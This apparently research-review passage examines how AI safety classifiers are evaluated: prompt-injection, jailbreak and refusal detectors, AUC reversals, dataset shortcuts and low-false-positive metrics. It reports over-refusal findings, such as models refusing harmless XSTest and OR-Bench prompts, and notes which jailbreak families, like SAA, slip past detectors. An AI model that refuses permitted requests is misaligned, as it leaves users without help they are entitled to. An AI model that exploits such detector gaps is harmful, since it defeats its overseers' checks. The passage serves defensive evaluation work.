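| Classifier | AUC, all prompts | TPR at 1% FPR, all prompts | AUC, HarmBench against Alpaca | AUC, HarmBench against XSTest |
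|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 0.932 | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 0.576 | 0.950 | 0.890 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 0.304 | 0.990 | 0.816 |

For all three harmful collections, ShieldGemma has a higher AUC than Latent Guard when the benign set is Alpaca and a lower AUC when it is XSTest. On AdvBench, ShieldGemma is 0.009 ahead with Alpaca and 0.111 behind with XSTest. On JailbreakBench, it is 0.034 ahead with Alpaca and 0.139 behind with XSTest.

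The two tests use the same classifiers, without retraining, and the same harmful prompts, so only the benign prompts differ. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because both HarmBench gaps are about three standard errors by Hanley and McNeil's formula, even without accounting for the two classifiers having scored the same prompts. This is a real example of the reversal illustrated by the invented detectors A and B.

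The mixture formula reproduces the published totals exactly. Two thirds of the benign prompts came from Alpaca and one third from XSTest, and weighting the separate AUCs in those proportions gives 0.939 for ShieldGemma and 0.959 for Latent Guard. ShieldGemma has the higher AUC as long as XSTest makes up less than about 17% of the benign prompts. If 2% of benign traffic resembled XSTest and the rest resembled Alpaca, ShieldGemma's AUC would be 0.990 and Latent Guard's 0.971. ShieldGemma has the lowest overall AUC, but it may well be better than Latent Guard for an ordinary chatbot. Neither dataset is a random sample of any product's traffic, so an operator would have to check this on real prompts.

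The crossover also depends on which harmful prompts the test uses. It is at 8% for AdvBench, 20% for JailbreakBench and 35% for HarmBench. If the test had used only HarmBench, ShieldGemma would have narrowly won on the published two-to-one mix too.

WildGuard matches or beats the other three classifiers in all six combinations of harmful and benign sets, and Llama Guard 3 always beats both ShieldGemma and Latent Guard. Only ShieldGemma and Latent Guard change places, but ShieldGemma falls from nearly level with Llama Guard 3 to last by a wide margin.

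TPR at 1% FPR falls even further. ShieldGemma catches 80% to 95% of the harmful prompts with the threshold set on Alpaca, and 15% to 31% with it set on XSTest. These figures are rough, since a 1% FPR on 250 benign prompts is only two or three false positives.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the harm

Before running any of these tests, Llorente-Saguer removed any final punctuation from the prompts. All the AdvBench prompts ended in a full stop, while only 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts ended in any punctuation. A rule that calls a prompt harmful if it ends in punctuation therefore had an AUC above 0.99. None of the HarmBench prompts ended in punctuation, so the same rule would have an AUC of 0.50 on HarmBench against Alpaca.

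Removing punctuation fixes only the difference that someone noticed. Fomin (2026) looked for the general problem in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in an email, web page or other text for an AI system to follow. The detector was a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B.

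Fomin first used standard five-fold cross-validation, which splits the prompts at random into five parts and tests each part with a probe trained on the other four. Every dataset therefore appears in both training and testing. The AUC was 0.996. Fomin then held out one whole dataset at a time and scored it with a probe trained on all the others. The AUC over all these scores was 0.912. For three other language models, the AUC was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points lower with the second method than with the first.

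A likely reason is that many of the datasets contain only one class. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 17 remained: six entirely malicious, five entirely benign and six mixed. All the Enron emails in the benchmark are benign, for example, so a probe can label them correctly just by recognising that they are Enron emails. The datasets are also easy to recognise, since a classifier trained to identify a prompt's dataset from its internal features was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

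Given the sizes of the datasets, a scorer could reach an AUC of 0.974 over the whole benchmark through this shortcut alone. It would recognise each prompt's dataset perfectly and score the prompt by the malicious share of that dataset: 1 for AdvBench, 0 for the Enron emails, 0.40 for a mixed dataset called Qualifire, and so on. All prompts in a dataset would get the same score, so the scorer couldn't separate attacks from harmless prompts within any dataset.

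The probe's 0.996 is therefore much less impressive than it looks, although this doesn't prove that the probe used the shortcut. Fomin identified 14 features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets, but removing them changed AUC by only 0.001, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin does not claim that those features cause the gap. The shortcut from single-class datasets can't fully explain the gap, because accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five mixed datasets when the dataset was missing from training, even though the source is much less predictive of the answer there.

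The fall from 0.996 to 0.912 mostly reflects how well a probe handles sources it wasn't trained on. It doesn't measure the effect of changing the benign prompts, because both totals use the same prompts and holding out a dataset changes only the training data.

Part of the difference may come from the pooling. Each held-out dataset is scored by a different probe, and about 98% of the malicious-benign pairs in the pooled AUC compare scores from two probes. As with the three languages, different score levels can lower the pooled AUC even if every probe ranks its own prompts well. This probably happened to some extent, because the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Cross-validation is much less affected, since its five probes are trained on nearly the same data.

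The AUC within a single mixed dataset avoids the pooling problem because one probe scores all the prompts. It ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 across the six mixed datasets. But these datasets differ in their attacks as well as their benign prompts, and the other 11 datasets have no AUC of their own. Holding out whole datasets is a good way to estimate how a newly trained detector will do on unfamiliar material. To isolate the effect of the benign prompts, however, a tester would have to train one probe and, without retraining it, score the same attacks against several benign sets excluded from its training.

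### False positives on different benign sources

Two studies of prompt-injection detectors test the same detectors on benign text from different sources, but they report false-positive rates at a fixed threshold instead of an AUC for each source.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 released detectors on text that an AI agent would read. Some of this text came from AgentDojo and τ-bench, simulated workplaces in which agents look up calendars, bank accounts or customer orders. Both include the correct sequence of lookups for each task. Liu ran these sequences without any attack and collected the tools' outputs, which were therefore certain to be benign. For comparison, Liu also sampled 7,504 passages from web pages, business emails and software documentation.

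In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) collected 1,472 benign prompts about security, system instructions and similar topics, and reformatted some of them, for example by wrapping them in the data format that software tools use.

These studies and Fomin's all include two of the same released detectors, ProtectAI v2 and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (the 86-million-parameter version), at their default settings. This makes it possible to follow each one across six benign sets:

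| Benign text | Source | ProtectAI v2, FPR | Prompt Guard 2, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, emails and documentation | Liu | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Five all-benign datasets | Fomin | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| Security-related prompts | Shire and Kim | 21.6% | 15.2% |
| AgentDojo tool outputs | Liu | 30.1% | 0.6% |
| Reformatted security-related prompts | Shire and Kim | 45.3% | 33.2% |
| τ-bench tool outputs | Liu | 66.9% | 0.0% |

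A single false-positive rate for either detector would mean very little, because the rate varies so much with the source of the benign text. ProtectAI v2 flags about one benign text in 26 in the top row and two in three in the bottom row. Prompt Guard 2 rarely flags tool outputs but often flags prompts about security. Its rate is lower than ProtectAI v2's in every row, so the ranking of the two detectors is the same for all the benign sources in the table.

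Qualifire Sentinel flags 18.2% of Liu's general text, nearly five times as much as ProtectAI v2, but only 0.9% of the AgentDojo outputs and none of the τ-bench outputs. The 15 detectors form 105 pairs, of which 33 change order on false positives between general text and AgentDojo, but only 15 change order between AgentDojo and τ-bench. Results from one kind of tool output are therefore a fairly good guide to another, even though the two benchmarks have different authors and data formats.

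Formatting explains some of the false positives. PIGuard, another of the detectors, flagged 24.6% of the software documentation, but 5.6% after Liu removed the links, tables and other markup. It also gives its maximum score of 1.00 to a message that says only that a password has been updated.

Shire and Kim found a reversal between two kinds of hard negatives. They took 872 of their security-related prompts from public collections by topic and wrote the other 600 themselves. They then trained three detectors, one that uses word and word-pair frequencies and two that fine-tune small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. The false-positive rates are at a threshold of 0.5, and those for the two language models are averages over five training runs:

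| Detector | AUC on the ordinary test | FPR, ordinary benign | FPR, public security prompts | FPR, written security prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.994 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.997 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 0.998 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |

DeBERTa is 15 points better than the word-frequency detector on the public prompts and 15 points worse on the written ones. The size of the gap on the written prompts is uncertain, because DeBERTa's rate there had a standard deviation of nearly nine points between training runs. Both sets would normally count as hard negatives, so a tester with only one of them could choose the detector that does worse on the other. When Shire and Kim added written hard negatives to the training data, this removed nearly all of the two language-model detectors' mistakes on the written test prompts but left many on the public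 ones.

### From false positives to AUC

A high false-positive rate at one threshold doesn't necessarily mean a low AUC. The benign prompts above the threshold might still score lower than nearly all the attacks. If a detector has a known TPR and FPR at one threshold, its AUC must lie between

TPR × (1 − FPR) and 1 − FPR × (1 − TPR).

DeBERTa's F1 and FPR on the ordinary test imply a TPR of about 98.7%, and its FPR on all the security-related prompts is 38%. Its AUC for the same attacks against those prompts could therefore be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.995. Each pair consists of an attack and a benign prompt. The lower limit counts only the pairs that the threshold puts in the right order, and the upper limit excludes only the pairs that it puts in the wrong order. DeBERTa's scores are mostly extreme, and in one training run 32% of the security-related prompts scored at least 0.9. The published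 results don't include how many attacks scored higher than those prompts, so the AUC remains unknown.

When a detector reports only a decision, its AUC is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, so the benign set affects it only through the FPR. ProtectAI v2's FPR is 14.4 points lower than Qualifire Sentinel's on general text and 29.2 points higher on AgentDojo outputs. For any fixed set of attacks, switching from general text to AgentDojo outputs therefore shifts the difference in AUC by 0.218 in Sentinel's favour. ProtectAI v2 has the higher AUC on general text and the lower AUC on AgentDojo outputs if its TPR on those attacks is anywhere from 14.4 points below Sentinel's to 29.2 points above it.

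Liu's comparisons of how many attacks each detector catches are harder to interpret. At a 1% FPR, PIGuard catches 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Among 15 detectors, it ranks first on BIPIA and 13th on AgentDojo, and the two benchmarks' rankings are almost unrelated (Kendall's tau of 0.01). The benign text may not be the only cause, because the attacks also differ between the benchmarks. Liu also found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data. None of the test attacks were among them, but the test attacks came from the same generator, which gives PIGuard an advantage on BIPIA unrelated to the choice of negatives.

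Shire and Kim's simplest detector checks prompts against a list of keywords and patterns, such as phrases that tell a model to ignore its instructions. On the ordinary test, it caught 3.5% of the attacks and flagged no benign prompts, so its AUC was 0.52. It flagged 22.9% of the benign security-related prompts. With the same attacks and those prompts as the negatives, its AUC is 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

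## Refusal detectors and the choice of compliant answers

The negatives for a refusal detector are compliant answers, which someone must generate by prompting a model. The sample therefore depends on both the prompts and the model. A model that often apologises or adds warnings produces different negatives from one that rarely does, even if neither ever refuses.

### Reading an answer and predicting a refusal

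Most refusal detectors read a finished answer. A different task is to predict a refusal from the prompt alone, or from the model's internal state before it starts writing. Prediction has a lower maximum AUC, because a model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. Suppose a model refuses half the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Even a predictor that uses these exact probabilities has an AUC of only 0.90, while a detector that reads the answers could reach 1.

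A predictor can also score well just by recognising harmful prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* sorts prompts into four groups: harmful and refused, harmful and answered, benign and refused, and benign and answered. A predictor that perfectly recognises harm but nothing else has an AUC of 1 if the tester compares only harmful refused prompts with benign answered ones, and 0.5 if the tester includes all four groups in equal numbers. The paper uses 50 prompts from each group to test ways of making a model refuse more or less. But it selects its internal "refusal features" by comparing only harmful refused prompts with benign answered ones, so some of these features may respond to harm in the prompt rather than the decision to refuse.

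### When the topic gives the answer away

Detectors that classify answers have a similar weakness, because a refusal often includes words from the request. Suppose a detector flags any answer that mentions weapons, drugs or hacking as a refusal. Such words appear in 90% of refusals, 2% of compliant answers to ordinary prompts and 90% of compliant answers to harmful prompts. The detector's AUC is (1 + 0.90 − 0.02)/2 = 0.94 if the negatives come from ordinary prompts, but 0.50 if they come from harmful ones.

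The labels can cause the same problem. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) used 42,899 answers to test classifiers that judge whether an answer is harmful. The labels came from the prompts, so a polite refusal of a harmful request counts as harmful, and a classifier could get a perfect score without reading any answers.

Four kinds of answer make it harder for a refusal detector to rely on topic or stock phrases. The examples are invented:

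| Kind of answer | Request | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with a harmful prompt | A fake doctor's note | "To whom it may concern: I examined Mr Lee on Monday..." |
| Help with a warning | Removing a wasps' nest | "I can't recommend doing this alone, but if you do, wait until dusk..." |
| Partial answer | Summarise an article and find the writer's home address | "The article argues that... I can't help with the address." |
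| Safe redirection | Losing ten kilos in a week | "That would be dangerous. Here is a plan for losing half a kilo a week." |

The first two are clearly negatives, but researchers disagree about the others. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) counts an answer that only offers an alternative as a full refusal, and any mixture of refusal and help as a partial one. Rao and colleagues also treat redirection as refusal, but they count an answer that first refuses and then helps as compliance. *RefusalBench* (2026) has a five-step scale on which partial compliance doesn't count as refusal, and gives tied votes the stricter label. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal if it stays on a harmful topic but leaves out the usable details.

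Whether partial refusals count as refusals can matter more than the choice of detector. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%, so counting partial refusals raises its refusal rate from 38% to 59.6%.

### How researchers have tested refusal detectors

Rao and colleagues largely avoided the topic problem when they built WildGuard's data in 2024. They gave each prompt to language models with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply, which produced both kinds of answer on the same topics. People labelled the test set, which comes from this data and has 597 refusals and 1,180 compliant answers. Refusals written on instruction may be more clear-cut than spontaneous ones, so the test could still be too easy.

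They reported F1 for all the prompts and for the harmful prompts alone:

| Detector | F1, harmful prompts only | F1, all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 94.0 | 88.6 |
| GPT-4 | 93.9 | 92.4 |
| MD-Judge | 85.7 | 55.5 |
| LibrAI refusal classifier | 84.1 | 70.1 |
| Keywords | 67.8 | 66.3 |

MD-Judge detects harmful answers, so Rao and colleagues counted every answer it labeled safe as a refusal. This works only where compliance is harmful, so it fails for benign prompts. MD-Judge is slightly better than the LibrAI classifier on harmful prompts but almost 15 points worse on all prompts, where labeling every answer a refusal would score 50.3. The harmful prompts and the full set also differ in their refusals, and F1 depends on the share of refusals, so the compliant answers may not explain the whole change in relative performance.

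Rao and colleagues examined the mistakes of an early version of their classifier and found that most of the difficult categories were compliant answers with caveats or warnings. They had GPT-4 write more answers of this kind for the training data.

XSTest shows how much a refusal detector's FPR depends on which model wrote the answers. Röttger and colleagues labelled the answers by hand and compared their labels with those from a string match, which looks for keywords only at the start of an answer. On the safe prompts, GPT-4 fully or partially refused 21 times, but the string match flagged 33 answers. At least 12 of GPT-4's 229 compliant answers were therefore false positives, an FPR of 5.2% or more. One of them began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". For a Mistral model on the same prompts, the string match flagged only four answers, so the FPR was at most 1.6%.

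The string match also missed most of this Mistral model's refusals of unsafe prompts. It flagged 7.5% of the answers as refusals, although the model had fully refused 23.5% and partially refused 12.5%. On the safe prompts, it still ranked all five model versions in the same order as the human labels did, so a crude detector can be good enough for ranking models when the differences between them are this large.

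*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tests for unnecessary refusals on a larger scale than earlier work, with 80,000 prompts. The researchers had a language model write harmful prompts and rewrite each one into five borderline but harmless versions, then kept the versions that a majority of three other models judged safe. A hard subset of about 1,000 contains prompts that several leading models had refused. The researchers also included a separate set of 600 harmful prompts to identify models that answer everything. Because they selected the hard subset for refusals, refusal rates on it don't apply to ordinary use. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard subset and 73% of the full set.

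Cui and colleagues used keywords to detect refusals on the full set and a GPT-4 judge on the two smaller ones. On samples of answers, the two methods differed by 2.4% for a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and by 1.2% for Llama 3 70B. Differences this small are negligible next to a refusal rate of 73%, but they would matter for Llama 3.1 70B, which refused only 3.0% of the hard subset according to the GPT-4 judge.

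Several 2026 papers check language-model judges against people, and the judges mostly err by mistaking compliant answers for refusals. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a panel of three automatic judges caught all 20 refusals in a sample of 50 answers but wrongly flagged five of the 30 compliant ones. The human annotators had split two to one on all five. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) deliberately sampled difficult answers, such as long refusals and refusals without the usual keywords. Where its two judges agreed with each other, they caught 59 of 60 refusals and wrongly flagged seven of 29 compliant answers, an FPR of 24%. The rate on ordinary answers is probably much lower.

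Leaving out difficult answers has the opposite effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports 96.3% agreement between WildGuard and human annotators, but only on the 401 of 450 answers where the annotators agreed with each other. WildGuard matched the majority label on 89.5% of all 450 answers, which means it matched on only about a third of the disputed ones.

A few prompts can also determine the result. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) had native speakers review 320 of its judge's labels in each of five Indian languages. Cohen's kappa was between 0.85 and 0.91 in four languages but 0.56 in Telugu, where four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements. More answers to the same prompts would not have made the Telugu estimate much more reliable.

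In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two judges' measurements correlated at 0.990 for refusals of harmless prompts, but only at 0.356 for compliance with harmful ones. The judges disagreed mainly about answers with disclaimers, indirect help or a cautious opening. Clearer categories may reduce such disagreement. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), a judge that sorted 200 answers into help, deflection and outright refusal had kappas of 0.89 and 0.93 with two reviewers.

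None of these studies keeps the refusals fixed and changes only the compliant answers.

### From detector errors to a refusal rate

Researchers mostly use refusal detectors to estimate how often a model refuses. If θ is the true refusal rate, the share of answers that the detector flags is

observed rate = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ).

Suppose a model refuses 1% of harmless requests, and the detector has a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 2%. The observed refusal rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% = 2.96%, almost three times the true rate. Out of 10,000 answers, the detector flags 98 of the 100 refusals and 198 compliant answers.

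Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

estimated rate = (observed rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

Here it gives (2.96% − 2%)/(0.98 − 0.02) = 1%, as it should.

If the tester measured the FPR on an easy sample of compliant answers and got 0.5%, the estimate would be (2.96% − 0.5%)/(0.98 − 0.005) = 2.5%. The correction would remove less than a quarter of the error, although the formula is right and the detector hasn't changed. This could easily happen because the FPR, like AUC in the mixture formula, is an average over kinds of negative. If the detector flags 0.5% of plain answers and 10.5% of answers with warnings, and 15% of the model's compliant answers carry a warning, its real FPR is 2%. A tester who used only plain answers would measure 0.5%.

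An error in the TPR matters much less when refusals are rare. If the tester used a TPR of 90% instead of 98%, the estimate would be 1.1%. The FPR has to be precise as well as representative. An FPR estimated from 10 false positives in 500 compliant answers has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1% to 3.6%, so the corrected refusal rate could be anywhere from below zero to 1.9%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction to count similar review comments, sets negative estimates to zero.

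The correction can also mislead when a tester compares models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing a judge's error rates for another model assumes that those rates stay the same. Suppose models A and B both refuse 1% of requests. A never adds warnings, so the detector's FPR on its answers is 0.5%. B adds warnings to 35% of its compliant answers, which raises the FPR to 4%. The observed rates are 1.5% for A and 4.9% for B. If the tester corrects both with an FPR of 2%, A's estimate is zero and B's is 3.1%, even though the models differ only in how often they add warnings.

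*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of a task, uses this kind of correction only as a sensitivity check. Its judge reports too many violations, so the paper includes a corrected rate to show how much the judge's errors affect the main result.

The safest way to measure the FPR is to have people label a random sample of the same model's answers to the same prompts. When refusals are rare, reading every flagged answer may take less work. In the example, a person who reads the 296 flagged answers finds 98 refusals. Dividing 98 by the TPR of 98% gives 100 refusals in 10,000 answers, or 1%, without any estimate of the FPR. This method depends more heavily on the TPR, so it works badly with a keyword list that misses nearly half of all refusals.

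*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) ran this kind of check on a phrase filter. Of the 67 answers the filter flagged in one dataset, 63 were refusals, all from Llama 3.1, so its overall precision was 94%. Its precision was zero for Gemma 3 and Mistral. It flagged one answer from each, and both were substantive answers with a refusal phrase in the middle.

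## What AUC leaves out at low false-positive rates

Even with a large random sample of the right benign traffic, AUC can favour the wrong detector. It is the average TPR over every FPR from 0 to 1:

AUC = ∫ TPR(u) du, for u from 0 to 1.

AUC is the average true-positive rate across all false-positive rates (FPRs) from 0% to 100%. FPRs above 10% make up 90% of that range, even though a detector that flags 10% of harmless prompts would be useless in most products. A deployed detector usually has to run at an FPR below 1%, and that region can add at most 0.01 to the AUC.

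A hypothetical detector E scores 2% of benign prompts above every harmful prompt and the other 98% below every harmful prompt. A second hypothetical detector, F, scores 90% of harmful prompts above every benign prompt but scatters the other 10% at random among the benign scores.

| | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector E | 0.98 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Detector F | 0.95 | 0.901 | 0.905 |

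An operator who can accept an FPR of 1% should choose F, because E would catch nothing at that rate. But F's lead below 1% adds only 0.009 to its AUC relative to E's, and E more than makes up for that at higher FPRs. A larger random sample would measure the AUCs of 0.98 and 0.95 more precisely, but E's would still be higher, so random sampling doesn't explain why E ranks above F.

The limits on AUC for a known operating point, which helped in interpreting the prompt-injection results, also work in reverse. For a known AUC, the TPR at a given FPR must lie between

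1 − (1 − AUC)/FPR and AUC/(1 − FPR).

If the lower limit that AUC sets on TPR is negative, TPR could be zero. AUC must exceed 0.99 to guarantee a TPR above zero at 1% FPR, and 0.999 to guarantee one at 0.1% FPR.

Most detectors do better than this worst case. If the harmful and benign scores follow two bell curves of the same width,

TPR = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) + Φ⁻¹(FPR)),

where Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula gives these values:

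| AUC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Guaranteed TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Even if the scores for harmful and harmless prompts are normally distributed with equal variance, a classifier with an AUC of 0.95 misses half the harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate (FPR). ShieldGemma has an AUC of 0.939, which under the same assumption predicts a true-positive rate of 0.44 at 1% FPR, but its actual rate is 0.304.

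### Jailbreak detectors at a 1% false-positive rate

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how much this matters for four detectors that use a model's internals. MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious. GradSafe compares gradients, which indicate how training on a prompt would change the model. HiddenDetect uses signals related to refusal in the activations. The fourth is a linear probe. For comparison, they added a perplexity filter, which measures how improbable the text is and does not use the internals.

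They ran all five on four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, using twelve families of published jailbreaks. The table gives averages over the twelve families, with thresholds that aim for an FPR of 1% on real users' prompts from ToxicChat:

| Detector | Llama-2, AUC | Llama-2, TPR | Llama-3, AUC | Llama-3, TPR | Mistral, AUC | Mistral, TPR | Vicuna, AUC | Vicuna, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
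| MTK | 0.935 | 0.125 | 0.962 | 0.174 | 0.943 | 0.160 | 0.912 | 0.369 |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 0.220 | 0.947 | 0.200 | 0.786 | 0.178 | 0.806 | 0.213 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 0.079 | 0.591 | 0.012 | 0.626 | 0.008 | 0.930 | 0.268 |
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 0.363 | 0.938 | 0.416 | 0.881 | 0.286 | 0.889 | 0.188 |
| Perplexity | 0.574 | 0.171 | 0.595 | 0.160 | 0.588 | 0.123 | 0.521 | 0.085 |

At 1% FPR, the linear probe on Llama-3 has the best average TPR, 0.416. MTK has a higher AUC on that model but catches less than half as many attacks at that rate. At 5% FPR, MTK has the higher TPR, 0.742 against the probe's 0.683, so the two ROC curves cross somewhere between 1% and 5% FPR.

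The five detectors form ten pairs on each of the four models, or 40 pairs in total. Ranking by AUC and ranking by TPR at 1% FPR give different orders in 10 of these pairs, and the detector with the highest AUC also has the highest TPR at 1% FPR only on Llama-2. At 5% FPR, the orders differ in four pairs. AUC therefore predicts the order reasonably well at 5% FPR but much less well at 1%.

Some of the reversals are less solid than others. The actual FPR on the 500 test prompts varied from 0.4% to 2.0%, and on Vicuna, MTK beats HiddenDetect but has more than three times as many false positives. Perplexity beats MTK on Llama-2 only because it catches every prompt from one family, SAA. Without SAA, the averages would be about 0.10 for perplexity and 0.14 for MTK. The probe's lead over MTK on Llama-3 is more solid, because the probe had slightly fewer false positives and both detectors missed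 SAA entirely. The researchers also caution against using the table to rank the methods in general, because they had to adapt HiddenDetect and, for three of the models, GradSafe.

### Large differences between attack families

An average over families also hides how unevenly a detector works. These are results for MTK on Llama-2 and Llama-3 with thresholds that aim for 5% FPR on ToxicChat:

| Attack family | Llama-2, AUC | Llama-2, TPR | Llama-3, AUC | Llama-3, TPR |
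|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.936 | 0.768 | 0.956 | 0.828 |
| AutoDAN | 0.969 | 0.936 | 0.984 | 0.956 |
| Zulu | 0.902 | 0.034 | 0.975 | 0.752 |
| SAA | 0.942 | 0.114 | 0.918 | 0.002 |

On Llama-2, MTK has nearly the same AUC for PAIR and SAA prompts, but it catches 77% of the PAIR prompts and 11% of the SAA prompts. On Llama-3, it catches one SAA prompt in 500 at an actual FPR of 3.2%. If the scores for harmful and benign prompts followed normal distributions with equal variance, the AUC of 0.918 would give a TPR of 0.55 at that FPR.

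Such a low TPR is possible because the SAA prompts have similar scores. If every attack scored just above 92% of benign prompts, AUC would be 0.92, but the detector would catch no attacks until the FPR reached 8%, and then it would catch all of them. Something close to this happens on Llama-2, where the TPR for SAA rises from 0.114 to 1.000 as the FPR goes from 5.4% to 7.6%, a difference of 11 benign prompts in the test set.

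The SAA prompts in the original collection all contain the same underlying request, so 500 of them provide less evidence than 500 different requests would. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a version with 850 different requests. MTK caught 11% of these on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 2% on Vicuna, but nearly all on Mistral.

Mistral has other gaps between AUC and TPR. MTK's AUC there is about 0.93 for both AutoDAN and DrAttack, but its TPR is 0.11 for AutoDAN and 0.12 for DrAttack. Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, 11 have at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUC of at least 0.85 and a TPR below 0.20. Nine still do when SAA is excluded.

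MTK's results also depend on its reference prompts. When the researchers redrew these at random and kept the test prompts fixed, the TPR for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0 to 1. In full repetitions with 50 random seeds, average AUC changed relatively little, but every run had at least one large family with a TPR below 0.20. The seeds in MTK's published settings gave the highest average AUC of all the runs on three models and the second highest on the fourth. The researchers don't offer a reason, but a fresh draw would probably give lower AUCs.

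### Thresholds set on curated prompts

The thresholds above come from real users' prompts. Many developers have only curated ones, so Tehabsim and colleagues also set thresholds that flagged 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of written instructions. They then measured the FPR on ToxicChat:

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
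| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

On WildChat, the FPR exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 cases, and removing prompts with obvious jailbreak wording hardly changed this. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could push the FPR up to about 9%, but most of these rates are well above that.

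For MTK and the probe, this happens because Dolly prompts get lower scores than real users' prompts, which makes the threshold too low. Both detectors also have Dolly prompts in their reference or training data. Calibration set size doesn't explain the problem, because equally small samples of ToxicChat gave MTK a lower FPR than Dolly did. ToxicChat thresholds worked better on WildChat than Dolly thresholds did, and WildChat thresholds worked better on ToxicChat, although neither match was exact.

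A threshold that is too low also makes detection look better. MTK catches 96.5% of attacks on Llama-2 with the Dolly threshold, supposedly at 5% FPR, but 57.0% with a threshold that gives about 5% FPR on ToxicChat. AUC doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

These are all published attacks, and the attackers didn't adapt them to the detectors. TPR here is the share of attack prompts that the detector flagged, whether or not the attack would have produced anything harmful. In a manual check of 40 answers that an automatic judge had labeled harmful, only three met a stricter standard of usable harm.

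### Measures for the low end of the curve

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting TPR at a stated low FPR for each attack family, together with the FPR on realistic traffic. They credit Carlini and colleagues with a similar argument in earlier security research. TPR at a fixed FPR is easy to interpret, but it describes only one point on the ROC curve, so detectors may rank differently at 1% FPR than at 0.1%.

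Partial AUC covers a range instead. It is the area under the ROC curve from an FPR of 0 to some limit α:

A = ∫ TPR(u) du, for u from 0 to α.

In terms of columns, ordinary AUC averages the heights for all the benign prompts, while partial AUC uses only the fraction α with the highest scores. Guessing gives an area of α²/2, and a perfect detector gives α. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* rescales the area so that guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1:

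partial AUC = ½ × [1 + (A − α²/2)/(α − α²/2)].

The paper uses a limit of 10%. One of its tests has 1,000 harmful requests about cyber-attacks and 750 benign ones about security. It compares ICP, the paper's own probe, with three language models that give each request a harmfulness score. Reversing the formula also gives the average TPR below 10% FPR, which is easier to picture:

| Detector | AUC | Partial AUC | Average TPR below 10% FPR |
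|---|---|---|---|
| ICP | 0.962 | 0.867 | 0.75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.957 | 0.889 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.893 | 0.80 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.948 | 0.877 | 0.77 |

ICP has the highest AUC and the lowest partial AUC, but the gaps are small. DeepSeek's lead in partial AUC is about 1.7 standard errors, assuming the two errors are independent, so this is weaker evidence of a reversal than the comparison of MTK and the probe on Llama-3. The 10% limit is also high. FPRs below 1% make up only a tenth of that range, so partial AUC can have the same fault as AUC on a smaller scale.

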